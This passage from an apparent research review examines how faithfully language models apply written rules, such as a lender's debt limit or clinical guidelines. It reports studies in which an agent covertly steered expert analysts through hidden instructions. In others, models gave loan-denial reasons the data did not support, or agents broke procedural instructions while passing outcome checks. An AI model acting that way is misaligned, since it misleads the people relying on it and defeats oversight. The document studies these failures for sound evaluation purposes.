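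Asking the model about its code helps somewhat in identifying invalid programs. In a follow-up, Zhang and Coston asked the older models which children they had trained on and how confident they were that this avoided distortion from services. The models could answer that their approach did not attempt to avoid it, and they did so for 306 of 410 invalid programs, but also for 104 of 830 valid ones. The answers depended heavily on the format. In 331 cases, a model answered that it had made no attempt when asked for a percentage but chose a level of confidence when offered categories, although the wording also differed slightly. Checking which rows the program keeps is quicker and more reliable than asking.

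### Experts who adopt the agent's choices

Human analysts are supposed to notice when a program answers the wrong question. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how independent such analysts are. They had 50 people with experience in causal inference (estimating what a programme or decision caused) analyse data with Claude Code. The participants had to estimate how an advisory programme had affected the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending the programme.

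The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them: whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which comparison method to use, which farms to include, and whether to weight farms by production. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, adds that it was also instructed to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that option.

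The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean the agent had no influence. For the choice of outcome measure, the figure was 92 percent, according to Zhang and Coston. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60 percent of the time.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent's assigned preferences on the four earlier choices predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues describe this result as exploratory, so it needs confirmation. It is plausible, though, because the choice of what to measure and which farms to count can largely determine whether a programme seems worthwhile.

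The analysts did not necessarily make mistakes, since both options were reasonable and an analyst with no strong view may sensibly accept a good argument. The agent also improved the work in other ways. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports severe flaws in method or code in 55 percent of analyses without the agent and 6 percent with it, and the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes.

The study also differs from ordinary use because the agent had instructions to argue for one side. The analysts were new to the subject, there was only one task, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. However, an agent without assigned preferences is not neutral either. In a check that Cornelißen describes, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If many organisations use the same model, its default choices could decide the same questions for all of them.

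Decision dependency differs from the farming study in that one of the options is wrong for the purpose. Experts in causal inference might well reject a program that trains on the wrong records, but the farming study did not test this. The analysts in Zhang and Coston's scenarios might also have less training. Turner warns that an analysis can look sound while resting on choices its author barely considered, and correct code makes such choices harder to notice.

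When the analysts explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A lender that wants to know who decided which past loans a program should learn from will probably find out more from the conversation log than from the analyst's report.

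## What makes models follow instructions more closely

Developers can train a model to depend more on its prompt, alter its internal activity while it runs, or restrict the answers it can give. Users can also apply a rule with ordinary code instead of relying on the model to follow it. Among simpler remedies, ordinary fine-tuning and matching demonstrations raise accuracy without making a model use the definitions in its prompt. Fully specified prompts work very well, but only for users who can write them.

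### Training on altered labels

A model can ignore its prompt as long as its prior expectation produces the right answer in training. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*. They took 22 classification datasets, deleted the instructions, and replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar". The model could work out the task only from the demonstrations in each prompt, which numbered 2 to 10 per label. They trained versions of Google's Flan-PaLM with 8 to 540 billion parameters this way.

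They then swapped the two labels in demonstrations of new tasks. Before symbol tuning, the models kept using the labels' usual meanings and scored far below chance. Symbol tuning raised average accuracy by 26.5 points for the smallest model and 34.0 for the largest, although the training data contained no swapped labels. But the average was not significantly better than random guessing, so the models had mostly stopped following the usual meanings without reliably following the new ones. The smallest model also lost 6 to 7 points on tasks with ordinary labels. Because the training prompts contained no instructions, the method teaches a model to follow demonstrations rather than written rules.

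Ye, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Guess the Instruction! Flipped Learning Makes Language Models Stronger Zero-Shot Learners*, did involve the instruction. They trained a model to produce the instruction $I$ from a case $x$ and a label $l$. To classify a new case, the model tries each label and picks the one that makes the actual instruction most likely. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(l \mid I, x) \propto P(I \mid x, l)\, P(l \mid x)$$

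The last term is the model's prior expectation of the answer, without any instruction. Ye and colleagues treat it as equal for all labels, so it drops out. At first the model produced the same instruction whichever label it was given, so they added a penalty for producing the instruction from a wrong label. On new label words, the 11-billion-parameter model beat a conventionally trained model of the same size by up to 20 F1 points. The new words meant the same as the old ones, so this is evidence that the model can adapt to new wording, but not that it can adapt to new rules.

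Later work on swapped labels has a similar limit, since a model that has learned one unusual mapping from training data may still fail to follow a new one in its prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that a model did much better with both fine-tuning and demonstrations than with demonstrations alone on a navigation task in which "no" meant that a route led back to its start. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise suggests that small models need more than demonstrations to override the meaning of a label.

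### Training on policies that contradict each other

Recent work trains models on the written rule, mostly for content moderation, where every platform has its own policy and often changes it. For *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) wrote policies at five levels of strictness for each of seven kinds of content, such as hate speech and drug sales. For some kinds, they also made versions with a single definition removed, such as one protected group. The same post could violate one policy and comply with another, so a model could not fit the training data with one fixed idea of hate speech.

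On posts and policy versions left out of training, the 9-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 91 percent on hate speech, compared with 87 for GPT-4o, and 73 percent on harassment, compared with 30. These gaps probably overstate the method's advantage, because GPT-4o dates from 2024, the test policies were variants of the training policies, and most of the labels came from a moderation tool built on GPT-4, with people reviewing only the disagreements. On an outside hate speech benchmark, the two models tied at 84 percent. The method also needs policies so clear that independent readers nearly always agree, and "good on balance" in the lender's rule is probably not clear enough.

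Two moderation models use related methods. *Shieldstral* (2026) pairs each text with the category it violates and with a closely related category it does not, so that the model has to tell the definitions apart. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, edits rules by adding exemptions or widening their scope, then relabels the same content to match. In its test, the correct label under the prompt's policy either matches or contradicts the label under a standard list of harms. The table shows accuracy for SingGuard with reasoning and for an ordinary model, on 500 examples per row.

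| Standard label | Label under the prompt's policy | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |

Average accuracy rose from 64.7 to 74.2 percent. SingGuard gained about 21 points on content that the policy prohibits and lost only about 2 on content that the policy allows, so it did not simply flag more of everything. The training made the model better at applying policies in general, but it does not seem to have made the model noticeably less dependent on its own idea of what is harmful. The ordinary model was 17.5 points more accurate when the policy agreed with the standard label than when they conflicted, and for SingGuard the difference was 19.1 points.

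How well such training carries over to new rules depends on how new the test rules are. In *AdaGuard* (2026), Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues at the bank Capital One kept 20 categories of content out of training. On policies for those categories, their small model reached an F1 of 88.2 percent, close to the 88.8 of a much larger general model. But Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, still reached 73.7 percent on the same test. The researchers derived their policies from public safety datasets, so a conventional idea of harm is enough to get many of the answers right. On the user-written policies in *DynaGuard* (2025), Llama Guard 3 reached only 13.1 percent.

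### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning has a model try out answers and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If a program can check the answers, developers do not need people to rate them. In *VerIF* (2025), two models did over 20 percent better on IFEval with 64 attempts at each prompt than with one. They could already produce many compliant answers but did not do so consistently, so reinforcement learning might help them follow instructions more reliably.

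Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, trained models on IFEval's 25 kinds of requirement and 29 new kinds, none of which appear in IFBench. They attached up to six requirements to each prompt and excluded contradictory combinations. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a program gave answer $i$ a reward $r_i$ for the requirements it met. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others for the same prompt:

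$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

It makes an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. AlpacaEval 2 measures the overall quality of answers. The last column shows results for a version that also rewarded quality.

| Test | Before | Program checks only | Checks and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
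| IFEval (kinds seen in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench (new kinds) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The gains carried over to new kinds of requirement, but unevenly. On IFBench, scores for requirements about words rose from 7.0 to 48.1, while scores for counting rose only from 45.3 to 53.1. IFEval scores fell when Pyatkin and colleagues left length or keyword requirements out of training, but barely changed when they left out requirements about capital letters. In another experiment, GRPO scored 10 points higher than DPO on IFEval with the same training prompts, but only about 1 point higher on IFBench.

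Models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences also did worse on limits below 20 than models trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range fixed this. Similarly, a lender's model trained only on debt limits near 40 percent might handle a limit of 40 percent better than one of 65 percent.

Quality dropped because the program checks only the requirements. One prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices and required certain keywords. The trained model ignored the question and just repeated the keywords. To prevent this, Pyatkin and colleagues gave compliant answers a bonus if a reward model rated them highly and a penalty if it did not. They call this a good balance, but it also removed most of the gain on new requirements. Shorter training may explain part of that loss.

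This approach has a more basic limitation for prediction rules. If a program can check whether "deny" is the right answer under a lending rule, it can usually apply the rule itself. The training is useful to a lender only if it improves compliance with rules that no program can check, which the experiments did not measure.

### When reasoning training makes compliance worse

Developers use the same kind of reward to train models to solve mathematics problems by reasoning at length. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such models follow instructions. Its benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three added requirements, such as answering in Chinese or without commas. The best of 23 open models, Qwen3-14B, met all the requirements of a problem only 50.7 percent of the time, and the larger Qwen3-32B did so 43.8 percent of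 the time.

To find out whether the training was responsible, Fu and colleagues trained ordinary models themselves. After learning from long worked solutions, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 13.6 to 23.1 percent on mathematics, but its compliance fell from 16.0 to 7.9 percent, a drop too large to be chance. Rewarding correct answers then raised its mathematics score to 32.8 percent and left compliance about the same. Three other models lost only about 2 points of compliance, which a test of this size cannot distinguish from noise, but they had started at 10 percent or lower, so their scores had little room to fall.

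Compliance was also lower when models reasoned for longer, but this doesn't show that longer reasoning was the cause, because harder problems also produce longer reasoning. Fu and colleagues therefore made a small model continue by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, and compliance fell as they did this more often. They suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the requirement and the answer. Repeating the requirement at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8 to 59.3 percent, but reduced its correct solutions from 70.0 to 63.8 percent. The rise in compliance supports their explanation.

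Reasoning itself probably doesn't make models worse at following instructions. It helped models resist contrary examples in a conversation, and Pyatkin and colleagues got their best IFBench scores, about 54, from untuned models that they trained to reason with rewards for following instructions. Their reasoning-trained Llama 3.1 beat the Tülu 3 version by nearly 10 points, though the two also had different starting points. Rewards for meeting requirements train a model to keep track of details such as a rule about commas, which rewards for correct mathematics do not.

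Reasoning has mixed effects on how well models apply written policies and follow unusual requests. SingGuard was about 2 points more accurate with full reasoning than without it, but took 7.3 seconds per case instead of 0.4. In tests by Kazemi Rad and colleagues, a 20-billion-parameter safeguard model had an F1 of 86.7 percent on new policies with little reasoning and 77.7 percent with a lot. They do not explain the drop, but a length limit that cut off long outputs could have caused it. On *Inverse IFEval* in English, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2 overall and the ordinary version 40.3. But when the model should have pointed out a flaw in the question, the reasoning version scored only 5.9, compared with 34.8 for the ordinary version. A reasoning model may therefore be better at carrying out a strange instruction but worse at noticing a mistake in a lender's application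 form.

### Steering the model from inside

Anyone who runs an open model can also intervene while it processes a prompt. Activation steering changes the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. To steer a model towards swapped labels, one can run it on prompts that require swapped labels and on matching ordinary prompts, then average the activations $h$ at one layer for each set. The difference gives a direction $v$, which one adds to the activations for new prompts:

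$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{swapped}} - \bar{h}_{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) steered a model between ordinary and swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news. A formula based on the steering strength $\alpha$ and the number of demonstrations predicted how likely the model was to use the swapped labels, with a correlation of 0.96. This correlation shows that the effect is predictable but does not measure its size. The model also needed many more demonstrations to adopt swapped labels than to adopt a persona.

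A vector like this encodes one known change of behaviour. A lender that wanted a different change would have to compute a new vector, so the method is a poor substitute for a model that follows the policy in its prompt. A more general vector might strengthen whatever instruction the prompt contains, but *Who is In Charge?* tried to favour the system message this way and found that it worked no better than random vectors.

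Attention steering makes the model draw more on a chosen part of the prompt. If the instruction gets a share $a$ of the model's attention, multiplying its weight by $\gamma$ and rescaling gives

$$a' = \frac{\gamma a}{\gamma a + 1 - a}$$

With $a$ at 5 percent and $\gamma$ at 10, the share rises to about 34 percent. The share for everything else in the prompt, including the applicant's income and debts, falls from 95 to about 66 percent, so a strong push towards the rule could make the model worse at reading the case. Ren and colleagues found a similar problem when blocking attention to one part of the prompt removed its intended influence along with the unwanted one. More attention to a rule also doesn't guarantee that the model applies it correctly.

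### Restricting the answer

Software can stop a model from giving an invalid answer by removing every option except the permitted labels. If $C$ is the set of permitted labels, the new probabilities are

$$P'(c) = \frac{P(c)}{\sum_{k \in C} P(k)}$$

Suppose a model has a 25 percent chance of answering "approve", a 15 percent chance of answering "deny" and a 60 percent chance of objecting to the rule. Restricting the output to the two labels raises the chances to 62.5 percent for "approve" and 37.5 percent for "deny". The ratio between them stays the same, so a model that was more likely to give the wrong label still is.

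This helps models that get the answer right but print it in the wrong form, such as those in *The Atomic Instruction Gap* that answered "2" instead of "B". It doesn't help a model that applies the wrong rule. When Farajidizaji and Raina asked for a wrong option and allowed only the letters A to D, their smallest model still picked the correct option on 71 to 96 percent of the questions it could answer, depending on the dataset. The restriction also hides the objection in the example above, unless the permitted answers include a verdict for such cases.

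### Letting code apply the rule

Writing a rule as code is the most reliable way to have it applied exactly. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe how organisations already do this in cybersecurity, where software enforces written policies on who may access what. A language model is still useful for turning documents into the facts the code needs.

For the lender's rule, the model would extract monthly income $M$, monthly debt payments $D$ and the time with the current employer, and rate the payment record $p$ from 0 to 1. The code sets $e$ to 1 if the applicant has been with the employer for at least two years and to 0 otherwise. It approves the loan if

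$$\frac{D}{M} \le 0.40 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{2p + e}{3} \ge 0.5$$

An applicant with an income of 5,000, debt payments of 2,100, three years in the job and a payment rating of 0.9 has a debt ratio of 42 percent, so the code denies the loan. If the lender raises the limit to 45 percent, the code approves it, regardless of what limit the model would otherwise apply. The formula weights payment record twice as heavily as employment, so an applicant with a spotless record and a short job history scores 0.67 on the second condition and passes.

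Writing the code also shows what the policy leaves open. The lender never said how to rate a payment record or what "good on balance" means, so whoever writes the code has to choose a scale and a cut-off, here 0.5. A model applying the original wording would have set both itself, perhaps differently for each applicant.

Errors can still enter at every step.

| Step | Done by | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
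| Remove the address | Code | Another document still reveals the neighbourhood |
| Extract income and debts | Model | Counts a one-off bonus as monthly income |
| Extract time with the employer | Model | Gives a nurse's years in the profession instead |
| Rate the payment record | Model | Uses its own idea of a good record |
| Apply the rule | Code | Denies at exactly 40 percent instead of above it |

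A small misreading can change the decision. If the model wrongly adds a bonus of 250 to the applicant's income, the debt ratio falls to exactly 40 percent and the code approves the loan. If the model extracts each of the four facts correctly 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all four right for only about 92 percent of applicants. The model may also apply the definition it expects instead of the lender's, for example by leaving out child support when the lender's policy counts it as debt. But these errors are easier to find than a skipped rule, because the lender can ask for the line of the document behind each number and have a person compare them.

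*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence for splitting the work. Models read conversations between a user and a chatbot, along with policies of about 21 rules each, and had to name the rules each conversation violated. GPT-5.5 did best, but named exactly the right rules in only 54.0 percent of cases. This fell to 35.3 percent when some rules were exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions, and to 12.9 percent when the policies also used invented concepts. The scoring is as strict as CL-bench's, because a single misjudged rule makes the whole answer wrong.

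Models found it hard to handle exceptions that override other rules. Code could do the overriding, but a model would still have to decide whether the facts that trigger an exception are present. Zhang and colleagues also designed a version of the test in which a model judges one rule at a time and software combines the verdicts. The model still applies each rule itself, so this version does not test a full split in which the model only establishes the facts and code applies the rules.

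Some rules can't be written as code. If the lender wants to approve applicants whose financial trouble is "temporary", no field in the application records that, so the model has to judge. The lender can still ask for that judgement separately, with its own definition of "temporary", and test how the judgement changes when the definition does, while code applies the rest of the policy.

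## What this means for high-stakes prediction

An organisation with a written rule can change how it makes decisions from a set date and cite the rule to explain them afterwards. If a model follows the rule only loosely, the organisation can do neither reliably. A hospital could adopt a new treatment threshold but still get advice based on the old one. An employer could drop its degree requirement while its model keeps rejecting people without degrees. A benefits office could send a family a notice citing a rule that played no part in the decision.

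### A revised policy that does not take effect

Suppose the lender raises its debt limit from 40 to 45 percent and tests two models on 1,000 past applications. Sixty of the applicants had debt ratios between the two limits and now qualify, but staff denied them all under the old policy. A model that ignores the change matches every past decision and scores 100 percent, while one that applies the new limit correctly scores 94 percent, so the lender would choose the wrong model. If the lender first corrects the 60 labels, the scores swap, but 94 percent might still look good enough to someone who doesn't know that the model denied every newly eligible applicant.

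Medicine provides real examples because its guidelines change often. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation with evidence from the updated guideline and asked for the current recommendation. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included everything clinically relevant about the change.

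| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Common errors included leaving out a condition and giving the wrong strength of recommendation. Most of these failures did not come from following the old guideline, and only 5.9 percent of Qwen3-4B's answers kept outdated content. Models also did worse on longer recommendations, so the last column partly measures completeness. Two physicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong.

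Answers most often kept outdated content when the update changed who was eligible or how strong the recommendation was. Outdated content appeared in 10.6 percent of answers about widened eligibility, compared with 3.0 percent for new recommendations, which have less old content to repeat. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence reduced outdated content from 5.9 to 4.3 percent, but the share of changes it fully applied rose only from 58.5 to 59.3 percent. A lender who adds "use the new limit, not the old one" might therefore get an answer that applies the new limit but omits its exception.

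### Naming a guideline and supplying it

Early medical tests mostly measured what models had learned, not whether they followed a guideline in front of them. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested models based on Llama 2 on 2,400 real patients with abdominal pain. The models often recommended less treatment than clinical guidelines call for, but they apparently were never given those guidelines. In one part of the study, the researchers did supply the rule, giving each laboratory result with its normal range and asking whether the result was below, within or above it. Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5 percent of the low results. Those models are now very old, and the result mainly shows how far the field has come.

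*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) also seems to have relied on models' own knowledge. GPT-5 had the highest adherence, at 63.2 percent, while even the weakest model recognised the content of 71.1 percent of recommendations.

In *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) compared naming a guideline with supplying the guideline itself. They wrote 30 cases in which an American guideline and one from elsewhere recommend different brain or spine imaging. When the prompt named no guideline, each of the three models they tested in 2025 chose the American option in 27 of the 30 cases. The table shows how often the models followed a guideline when the prompt specified one.

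| What the model had | Guideline | DeepSeek R1 | o3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the name | American | 86.7% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| | Other | 30.0% | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| The name and web search | American | 80.0% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| | Other | 50.0% | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| The full text | American | 93.3% | 100.0% | 93.3% |
| | Other | 86.7% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

A model cannot follow a guideline it doesn't know, so the results for names alone may reflect missing knowledge rather than disobedience. Including the full text removed most of the difference, and with 30 cases per cell, the rest could be chance. A lender should therefore paste its policy into the prompt. Given only "apply our 2026 credit policy", the model could fill in what most lenders do.

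Models do not always follow a guideline, even when they are given its text. In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the full text of a guideline with each of 7,458 invented cases. The models reached the guideline's decision in 57.6 to 75.8 percent of cases. When they had to ask for the patient's details one question at a time, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached it in 45.4 percent.

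Chen and colleagues also compared the steps in each answer with those in the guideline, using a mismatch score where zero is a perfect match. GPT-5.4 had the lowest score, 28.4 percent, but reached the right decision only 63.1 percent of the time. Qwen3-235B was right most often, 75.8 percent of the time, with a mismatch score of 41.2 percent. A correct decision is therefore weak evidence that the model followed the prescribed steps.

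These scores depend on the setup. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B agreed with the guideline's conclusion 83.2 percent of the time on the same 7,458 cases, compared with 60.9 percent in the original study. The two teams may have presented the guidelines or scored the answers differently.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether code applies a guideline better than a model does. Both received the same facts about lung cancer patients and had to choose the treatment scenario that applied. A small model with the guideline's selection rules in its prompt chose correctly in 59.5 percent of cases, compared with 79.9 percent for code. Written reasoning did not help the model (58.3 percent), and worked examples lowered its score to 35.4 percent. The researchers inferred the right answers from doctors' actual treatment plans, so some of the code's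 apparent errors may be cases where the doctor departed from the guideline.

### Errors that fall on unusual people

In Lu and colleagues' test, code scored slightly higher than the model for patients whose cancer had not spread, at 73.5 percent against 69.2 percent. For patients with metastatic cancer, code scored 86.8 percent and the model 49.1 percent. An overall score would not show how badly the model did on the second group. Similarly, if 50 of 1,000 loan applicants are self-employed, and the model mishandles the rule for 20 of them and makes no other errors, its error rate is 2 percent overall but 40 percent among the self-employed.

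Exceptions are a likely place for such errors. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented law on certifying spacecraft crews. In the other seven, it rejected eligible people. The researchers ran each of those seven cases ten more times, and the model was wrong every time.

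They then prompted the model to consider each exemption independently. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now accepted 20 ineligible people, and its accuracy fell from 90 to 65 percent.

Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which sells a rule engine that competes with language models. The engine scored perfectly because it runs the same rules that define the right answers. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, also got all 68 cases right in April. The strongest current models may well handle exceptions of this depth, but many organisations use cheaper models, and one of these, GPT-5-mini, got 75 percent right in March.

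### Good results that break an instruction

A lender may tell its model to compare an applicant's stated income with a payslip before deciding. If the model skips this step, it will still make the right decision for every applicant who reported their income honestly. Checking the decisions would therefore reveal the skipped step only when an applicant had misreported their income.

Checking only whether answers are correct can miss many broken instructions. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) gave 13 models 600 questions from businesses, along with relevant passages from company documents and instructions on scope, tone, format and procedure. Each model broke instructions between 660 and 1,330 times, or about one to two times per answer. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini both answered 86 percent of the questions correctly, but GPT-4.1-mini broke 1,077 instructions and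 Claude broke 731. The exact ranking deserves some caution because Claude Sonnet 4 was also the judge and the researchers work for Yellow.ai, which sells such systems. Many of the violations concerned tone and format, which matter less than a credit rule.

*EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tests models in situations closer to a lender's, where the retrieved documents lack necessary information or contradict each other. Models often answered when information was missing, despite an explicit instruction to refuse, and the best model recognised only 44.3 percent of the contradictions. In a loan application, a missing payslip or two different income figures should lead to a request for documents, and a model that chooses a plausible figure instead conceals the problem.

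*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 current models as agents on tasks in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. Some tasks came with instructions on how to do the work, such as checking a prerequisite before acting. The researchers checked separately whether the agent achieved the required outcome and whether it followed the instructions. In 30.6 percent of failed attempts at these tasks, the agent passed every check of the outcome but broke an instruction.

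That figure is a share of failures, not of all attempts. It also overstates how often this happens in ordinary use, because annotators added instructions to each task until a strong model failed. Even so, a tester who looked only at outcomes would have counted all of these attempts as successes.

The agents were also poor at asking for missing information. In one group of tasks, only the user knew a necessary fact, yet agents finished 29.5 percent of attempts without getting a reply from the user. They succeeded in 4.7 percent of those attempts, compared with 50.5 percent when they did get a reply. GPT-6 Astra was the best model at this, consulting the user 96.2 percent of the time.

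### The reasons an applicant receives

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant to the specific reasons for a denial. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and citing internal standards or a low score is not enough. Instruction faithfulness is therefore a legal concern. If a notice cites the 40 percent limit but the model denied the loan because of a short job history, the notice is wrong even if the applicant was over the limit.

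Asking the model for its reasons does not solve this. Agarwal and colleagues gave four models two versions of each of 8,373 mortgage applications that lenders had denied. One version placed the applicant in a neighbourhood with a large minority population, and the other in a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar relative income. Three of the four models denied the first version more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7 percent of applications in the first version and 34.0 percent in the second.

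When a model denied both versions, it also usually gave more reasons for the one in the minority neighbourhood. This was true even of Mistral 7B, whose decisions hardly differed between the two. Instructions against bias, including one to disregard the neighbourhood, did not reliably help. Across the models, they widened the gap in how often the reason was "other", from which an applicant cannot learn what to fix.

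Some of the reasons given for denials probably had no basis in the applications. The list of nine permitted reasons included credit history and employment history, but the applications contained neither. The figures in the applications bear directly on only two or three of the nine reasons, yet one model gave an average of about three reasons per denial.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) points out that for food assistance in California, the official notice is often the only public account of how the agency applied its rules. A family that appeals will argue against the reason given in the notice, so if the decision was based on a different reason, the appeal may address the wrong issue.

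The European Union's AI Act treats several of these uses as high-risk, including assessing a person's creditworthiness, selecting job candidates and deciding eligibility for essential public benefits. Providers of such systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions for use. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and can disregard or reverse its output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to competent people.

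The Act does not mention instruction faithfulness, but both duties depend on it. An accuracy figure based on decisions under an old policy does not measure how well the system applies the current one, and an overseer cannot reverse an override that nobody notices. When adopted in 2024, the Act set most high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so an organisation needs to check which date now applies.

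Agarwal and colleagues note that private bodies also set requirements, with Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy mortgages from American lenders, now requiring those lenders to document and oversee their AI systems.

### Testing the loan rule before using it

A lender can find many of these problems before they affect applicants. It needs a set of test applications, with the correct decision for each under every version of the policy it plans to test. Code can calculate the correct results for the debt rule. For judgements such as "good on balance", two people who know the policy should decide separately, then resolve any disagreements. The set can include real applications for their realistic documents and invented ones for missing cases, such as applicants just above the old limit.

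The lender then changes one part of the instruction, or one fact about the applicant, at a time.

| Change | Applications to check | Result if the model is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| None (send the same prompt again) | Random sample | Same decisions |
| Reword the debt rule | Random sample | Same decisions |
| Raise the debt limit from 40 to 45 percent | Ratios of 41 to 45 percent, otherwise good | Denials become approvals |
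| The same | All other ratios | Same decisions |
| Reverse the debt rule, so that low ratios lead to denial | Good payment record and employment | Every decision reverses |
| Shorten the employment requirement to one year | 12 to 23 months in the job, middling payment record | Denials become approvals |
| Count employment twice as heavily as payment record | Strong on one and weak on the other | Decisions reverse |
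| Change only the neighbourhood | Random sample | Same decisions |

The first row is the baseline for the others. In MultiVerse, two runs of the same agent on the same task gave different outcomes in 21.7 percent of comparisons. The average success rate was 49.2 percent, but agents succeeded in all three runs only 32.9 percent of the time. A one-word loan decision should be much more stable than a long office task, but the lender still needs to measure how stable it is.

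The lender should report results separately for groups that the policy treats differently, such as the self-employed, and for groups that the law protects. It should also test with the complete prompt it plans to deploy, because even a general sentence about profitability can change a model's output.

For each wrong decision, the tester should record whether the output disclosed the departure from instructions, for example in a field for objections. The tester should count undisclosed departures separately because staff are unlikely to catch them later. A model that breaks the rule in 3 percent of cases but always flags it may be safer than one that breaks it in 1 percent without flagging it.

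Wrong answers can also hint at their cause. *GT-FENG* (2026) describes a method for questions about public benefits, where the right answer depends on the state and the year. The method compares each wrong answer with the rules of other states and earlier years, and labels the answer ambiguous if the matches point to different kinds of error. A lender could similarly compare wrong answers with its old policy and with common industry rules. If the model denies someone at 42 percent under the new 45 percent limit, the old limit of 40 would explain it. A denial at 44 percent would be ambiguous, because it would fit both the old limit and another lender's limit of 43.

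Passing a test once is not enough, because developers update their models. When Simpson and colleagues repeated their test in April 2026 with the same prompts and model names, Claude Opus 4.6 had improved from 61 to 67 of the 68 cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had fallen from 62 to 60. Sonnet's change could easily be noise, but Opus's is harder to explain that way because it had failed all 70 repeated attempts at the seven cases it first missed. The researchers had earlier found a fault in their testing software that lowered another model's score, so the software may have changed too.

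The same team couldn't retest GPT-5.3 because OpenAI had withdrawn it. A lender can ask for a fixed version of a model where the developer offers one, but will eventually have to switch to another. The lender should keep its test set and repeat the whole test after every change to the model, the prompt or the surrounding software.

### How many cases are enough

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the $n$ cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

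$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 cases and no failures, the bound is 0.99 percent. A lender that decides 20,000 applications a year could therefore pass this test and still make nearly 200 wrong decisions. A single failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 percent. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

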